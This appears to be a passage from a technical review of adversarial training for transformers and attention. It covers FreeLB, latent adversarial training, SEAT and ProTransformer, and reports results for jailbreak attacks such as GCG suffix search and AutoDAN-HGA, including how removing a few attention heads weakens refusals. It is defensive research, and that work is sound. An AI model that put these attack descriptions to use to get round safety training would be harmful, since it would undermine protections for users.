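Most adversarial training of transformers does not perturb attention directly. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) perturbs the word embeddings. It takes several gradient steps that increase the loss, scaling the perturbation back whenever its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Each step also yields a gradient for the model's parameters with almost no extra computation, so FreeLB averages these gradients and updates the model once. It was designed to improve performance on ordinary text. On GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, it raised BERT-base's score from 78.3 to 79.4 and the larger RoBERTa's from 88.5 to 88.8.

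A perturbed embedding or hidden state reaches the output of the next attention head in two ways. If the perturbation changes the attention weights from $\alpha_t$ to $\hat\alpha_t$ and the value vectors from $v_t$ to $\hat v_t$, the head's output changes by

$$\hat o - o = \sum_t \alpha_t(\hat v_t - v_t) + \sum_t (\hat\alpha_t - \alpha_t)\,\hat v_t$$

The first sum is the change in output due to the values, and the second is the change due to the attention weights. Suppose two tokens have values of 1 and −1 and equal weights, so the output is 0. If the perturbation raises the first token's value to 1.2 and its weight to 0.6, the output becomes 0.32. The change in value contributes 0.10 and the change in weights contributes 0.22. Attention AT perturbs only the weights, whereas FreeLB changes both.

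FreeLB may train attention very little in practice. Wu and colleagues report that FreeLB and a similar method, SMART, hardly changed the attention maps, though they give no measurements. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the gradient through the attention weights is weak in image transformers. A similarly weak gradient could explain this result, because it would lead the adversary to exploit mostly the values.

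Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs a network's hidden states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed four layers of a language model and limited the perturbation's length separately at each layer. Their perturbations push the model toward a specific harmful answer, whereas earlier versions of LAT pushed it away from the desired one. Training then teaches the model to refuse despite the perturbations.

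Sheshadri and colleagues applied this adversarial training to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, together with a method that perturbs embeddings. GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a harmful suffix, succeeded on 19.7% of requests with the original model, 3.9% after ordinary refusal training and 0.9% after the combined adversarial training. The adversarial training needed nine times as much computation as refusal training alone, and lowered the model's score on the MMLU exam from 63.9% to 61.3%. They still found ways to jailbreak the model by hand.

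In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared three places to perturb a language model that classifies film reviews. The table shows how often the GCG attack changed the model's answer.

| Model | No defence | Words | Embeddings | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 58% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 99% | 35% | 35% | 10% |
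| Pythia-1.4B | 97% | 19% | 19% | 14% |

Adversarial training on hidden states worked best for all three models. However, it updated every parameter, while the embedding method updated less than 1% of them, so where the adversary acted may not fully explain the difference. Even with hidden states, an eight-step adversary accounts for about two thirds of the computation.

He and colleagues also showed how attention can undermine a defence. In a version of LAT that needs less computation, they trained only a small correction to the hidden states of one layer. When they corrected just the last token, attention in the next layer could still bring in the perturbation from earlier tokens, and GCG succeeded against Pythia 61% of the time. Correcting the last 20 tokens cut this to 26%. Their theory separates the effects of the values and the attention weights, but their main experiments don't measure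 how much each contributes.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) can change a model's attention because it can update the matrices that compute it. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) perturbs hidden states at four depths while updating the query, key, value and output matrices, along with parts of the feed-forward networks. It limits each perturbation to a length of 6, while *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a limit of 2 for three different models. Perturbations of the same length can change attention by different amounts, depending on how each layer turns hidden states into attention scores.

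### Stable attention on top of BERT

Hu and colleagues do perturb attention weights, though not BERT's own. For their 2022 method, SEAT, they placed a single additive attention layer on top of BERT and trained new weights $\tilde\alpha$ for that layer. If $y(\cdot)$ is the prediction under a given set of weights, the objective is

$$\min_{\tilde\alpha}\ D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\alpha)\big) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D\big(y(\tilde\alpha), y(\tilde\alpha+\delta)\big) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{top}}(\alpha, \tilde\alpha)$$

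In order, the three terms enforce SEAT's conditions on the prediction, its stability and the highest-weighted words. Because there is only one attention layer to perturb, SEAT does not have to divide a perturbation limit across heads and layers.

Hu and colleagues tested stability by adding random noise to one word's embedding and measuring how much the prediction changed. They call this measure TVD, but a TVD cannot exceed 1 and some of their figures exceed 20, so the numbers are useful only for comparison. In the BERT results below, lower values mean greater stability.

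| Training | Emotion | SST | Hate speech | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.127 | 2.605 | 1.771 | 2.500 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.043 | 0.036 |
| Random noise on attention | 0.232 | 0.127 | 0.277 | 0.142 |
| Attention AT | 0.119 | 0.156 | 0.230 | 0.189 |
| SEAT | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.003 |

SEAT was the most stable on all four datasets, and its F1 scores were close to or better than those from ordinary training. Attention AT, which searches for a worst-case perturbation, beat random noise on only two of the four. Training on perturbed embeddings was more stable than either, which is unsurprising because the test also perturbs embeddings.

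SEAT's attention weights barely changed under the noise, with a JSD below 0.00001 on every dataset. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of a stable explanation, but weights that hardly depended on the text would also give a JSD near zero. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack designed for the trained model.

### A robust average without retraining

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *ProTransformer*, changed how a trained model combines the value vectors, which requires no adversarial training. They start from the fact that an ordinary attention output is the solution to a weighted least-squares problem:

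$$\sum_j a_j v_j = \arg\min_z \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z\rVert^2$$

Squaring the distances gives a value vector far from the others a large influence on the result. Hou and colleagues replace the square with penalties that grow more slowly. The one that worked best for BERT stops growing beyond a distance $\gamma$. To find a solution, the model starts from the ordinary average $z$ and repeatedly computes

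$$w_j = \max\!\left(\frac{1}{\lVert v_j - z\rVert} - \frac1\gamma,\ 0\right), \qquad z \leftarrow \frac{\sum_j a_j w_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j w_j}$$

Suppose three tokens have values of 1, 1.2 and 10 and attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The ordinary weighted average is 2.88. With $\gamma = 4$, the third token is too far from this average to count, so one update gives 1.11.

The estimator is vulnerable to attacks on the attention weights because it takes them as given. If an attacker raises the third token's weight to 0.6, leaving the other two at 0.2 each, the average starts at 6.44. The two ordinary tokens are more than 4 away from that average, so the same update discards them and returns 10. ProTransformer should therefore help against unusual values, but it can make matters worse when an attack like Attention-Fool captures most of the attention.

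The main experiments mostly tested attacks on text. The table gives BERT's accuracy on AG News with no attack, under TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, and under DeepWordBug, which introduces typos.

| Defence | No attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 19.7% | 37.5% |
| FreeLB | 94.2% | 38.0% | 56.1% |
| Training on the same attack | 94.1% | 42.1% | 42.4% |
| ProTransformer | 93.2% | 39.2% | 51.8% |
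| ProTransformer and training on the same attack | 94.0% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Without retraining, ProTransformer did about as well as FreeLB against synonyms and somewhat worse against typos. Combining it with adversarial training worked best. The default three updates per layer increased the average running time from 6.1 to 14.3 milliseconds, and this slowdown occurs every time the model runs.

On small photographs, an attack that follows the gradient reduced an ordinary image transformer's accuracy from 98.7% to 1.8%, but ProTransformer kept it at 48.1%. This may overstate ProTransformer's robustness, because once the estimator discards a token, small changes to that token no longer affect the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow even if a larger change would succeed. The text results don't have this problem because TextFooler tries word substitutions instead of following gradients.

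For the chatbot Vicuna, the success rate of jailbreak suffixes fell to 1.8% at the best setting, but these suffixes were built for the unmodified model. Hou and colleagues also tested attacks aimed at the modified model, which are a better guide to security. The best penalty varied between models. They left training a large model with the new attention to future work.

### Large models since 2025

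No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a large language model against worst-case changes to its attention scores. Recent work has mostly continued to perturb embeddings or hidden states. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, starts from embedding perturbations and argues that existing methods put too little emphasis on rare, high-loss examples.

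The closest experiment on attention in language models removes whole heads at random. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* that disabling a small share of heads made chat models comply with harmful requests. They then fine-tuned four models on refusals while randomly dropping half the heads in every layer. Before fine-tuning, the AutoDAN-HGA jailbreak produced harmful replies 71% of the time with Llama 2 and 100% with the other three models. Afterward, the rates were 0 to 2% for three models and 21% for Qwen2. Scores on general tests changed little.

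The main results compare these models only with the originals, so they don't separate the effect of dropping heads from that of additional training on refusals. No adversary chose which heads to drop. "Layer-wise Adversarial Patch Training", from *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), also uses random perturbations despite its name, adding them to hidden states.

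Some training of vision-language models targets attention maps. *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness in Vision-Language Models* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on adversarially perturbed images and adds a loss that corrects the text-guided attention map when the perturbation distorts it. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, use the text encoder's responses as guidance instead. They argue that matching image features treats all changes as equally important, while matching predictions depends too much on the candidate texts.

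Robust attention tended to be sharp in Kitada and Iyatomi's classifiers, but studies of image transformers suggest it need not be. *PatchGuard* (2025) grouped brain scans by how widely the last layer spread its attention, and found that attacks did less damage when attention was more spread out. Adversarial training also spread it further. The link between spread and damage is a correlation across images, which may differ in other ways, so it doesn't establish that spreading attention makes a model robust.

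A change in attention may not indicate general robustness. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and Hadfield-Menell (2026) fine-tuned an image transformer on corrupted images. Its attention changed and it performed better on new images with the same corruptions, but the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of corruption. Theory has not isolated attention as the adversary's target either. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a model in which training updates only the query, key and value matrices, but the adversary perturbs the input.
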